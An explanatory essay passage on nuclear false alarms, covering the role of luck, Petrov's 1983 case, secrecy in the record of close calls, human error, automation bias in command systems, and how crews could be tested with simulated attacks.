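In *Power, luck, and scholarly responsibility at the end of the world(s)* (2020), the political scientist Benoît Pelopidas wrote that political and military leaders had long acknowledged the role of luck, while scholars had failed to account for it. In his article *The unbearable lightness of luck*, he argued that overconfidence in people's ability to control nuclear weapons is itself dangerous. A government that mistakes a lucky escape for good management may see no reason to change anything.

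An alarm ended well through luck if nobody had arranged the thing that stopped it. The direct lines that let officers check the false attack of November 1979 were good design and owed little to chance. But the alarm also came when nobody expected a war and the sensors were not tracking real Soviet missiles, and that timing was partly luck.

Petrov's case is harder to judge. He believed that his colleagues would have confirmed the attack, and if so, the outcome at Serpukhov-15 depended on who was on duty. But if officers higher up would have rejected the report, as Podvig thinks, his being there mattered much less. People who disagree about how lucky the world was in 1983 mostly disagree about what those officers and the Soviet leaders would have done next, and neither side has the documents to prove its view.

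Secrecy makes the false alarms harder to assess. The political scientist Andrew Bennett writes that classified material will keep any list of close calls biased and incomplete, so the known cases are only a lower bound. The public did not know about the alarm of 28 May 1980 until the National Security Archive published Brown's report in 2012. False warnings during the Cuban missile crisis also stayed almost unknown for many years. Chatham House points out that strict punishment can discourage people from reporting errors, and mentions a reported 2014 case in which the Air Force suspended 34 missile launch officers for cheating on proficiency tests.

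Secret false alarms could improve the record of the people in charge, since none led to nuclear war. Adding a hundred of them would lower the upper bound on the failure rate per alarm, but it would also mean that the systems had produced many more opportunities for disaster. The most informative secret case would be one in which officers believed a false report for longer than Petrov or the NORAD staff did, and those officers would have had the strongest reason to hide it.

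### People who cause alarms, and people who believe them

People caused some of the false alarms, so the record is not simply one of sensible people against unreliable computers. A Soviet commander's demonstration and a wrongly set switch in Australia both caused false alarms, and a person may have caused the NORAD alarm of 1979. Podvig treats violations of procedure as a separate source of false alarms, alongside technical faults and natural phenomena.

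People would still have to install, test and repair an automatic launch system, and all three of those incidents involved tests, training data or demonstrations. Human error is sometimes an argument for automation, since automation would prevent mistakes made while trying to impress visitors. But it would do more to remove the officers who catch such mistakes than the people who make them.

People can also rely too heavily on an automated system or stop checking it, a tendency called automation bias. In his chapter for SIPRI, Borrie notes that it has contributed to accidents in fields from aviation to medicine, where software helps doctors make decisions. He asks whether anyone would have time to check the system in a nuclear crisis. He also mentions a separate problem, in which operators realise something is wrong but cannot diagnose it quickly enough to prevent harm.

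Borrie saw signs of the danger in June 1980, when American duty officers followed the required steps even though, in his view, it should arguably have been clear that something was wrong with the system. He had similar doubts about the officers in Perimeter's bunker, and quoted Hoffman, who asked of crews drilled repeatedly on a checklist, "wouldn't they naturally do as they had been trained to do?" The American case is less worrying than it looks, because commanders could reverse precautions such as starting the bombers' engines.

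Borrie compared a nuclear command system to a dumb-bell, with detection and launch as the weights and assessment and decision as the bar between them. Machines already do much of the work of detection and launch, but as far as anyone knows, humans still do the assessing and deciding. A computer could come to dominate those steps without receiving launch authority, by supplying the only interpretation of the data that an officer has time to read.

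Better computers may make this harder to resist. The poor reputation of Soviet equipment had helped keep operators from trusting it too much. If engineers cut the hypothetical false alarm rate from 1 in 1,000 to 1 in 100,000, an alarm from a single sensor would mean roughly a 50 per cent chance of attack, and officers would be right to trust it more than before. But false alarms would come only about once every 270 years, so an officer facing one would almost certainly have no experience of proving the machine wrong.

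Commanders could make up for some of that by putting false attacks into exercises and counting how often crews confirm them. To show with 95 per cent confidence that crews fail less than 1 per cent of the time, commanders would need about 300 independent trials without a failure. The crews would also have to believe that each attack might be real, which is difficult to arrange safely. After enough exercises, they might start treating a real attack as another test.
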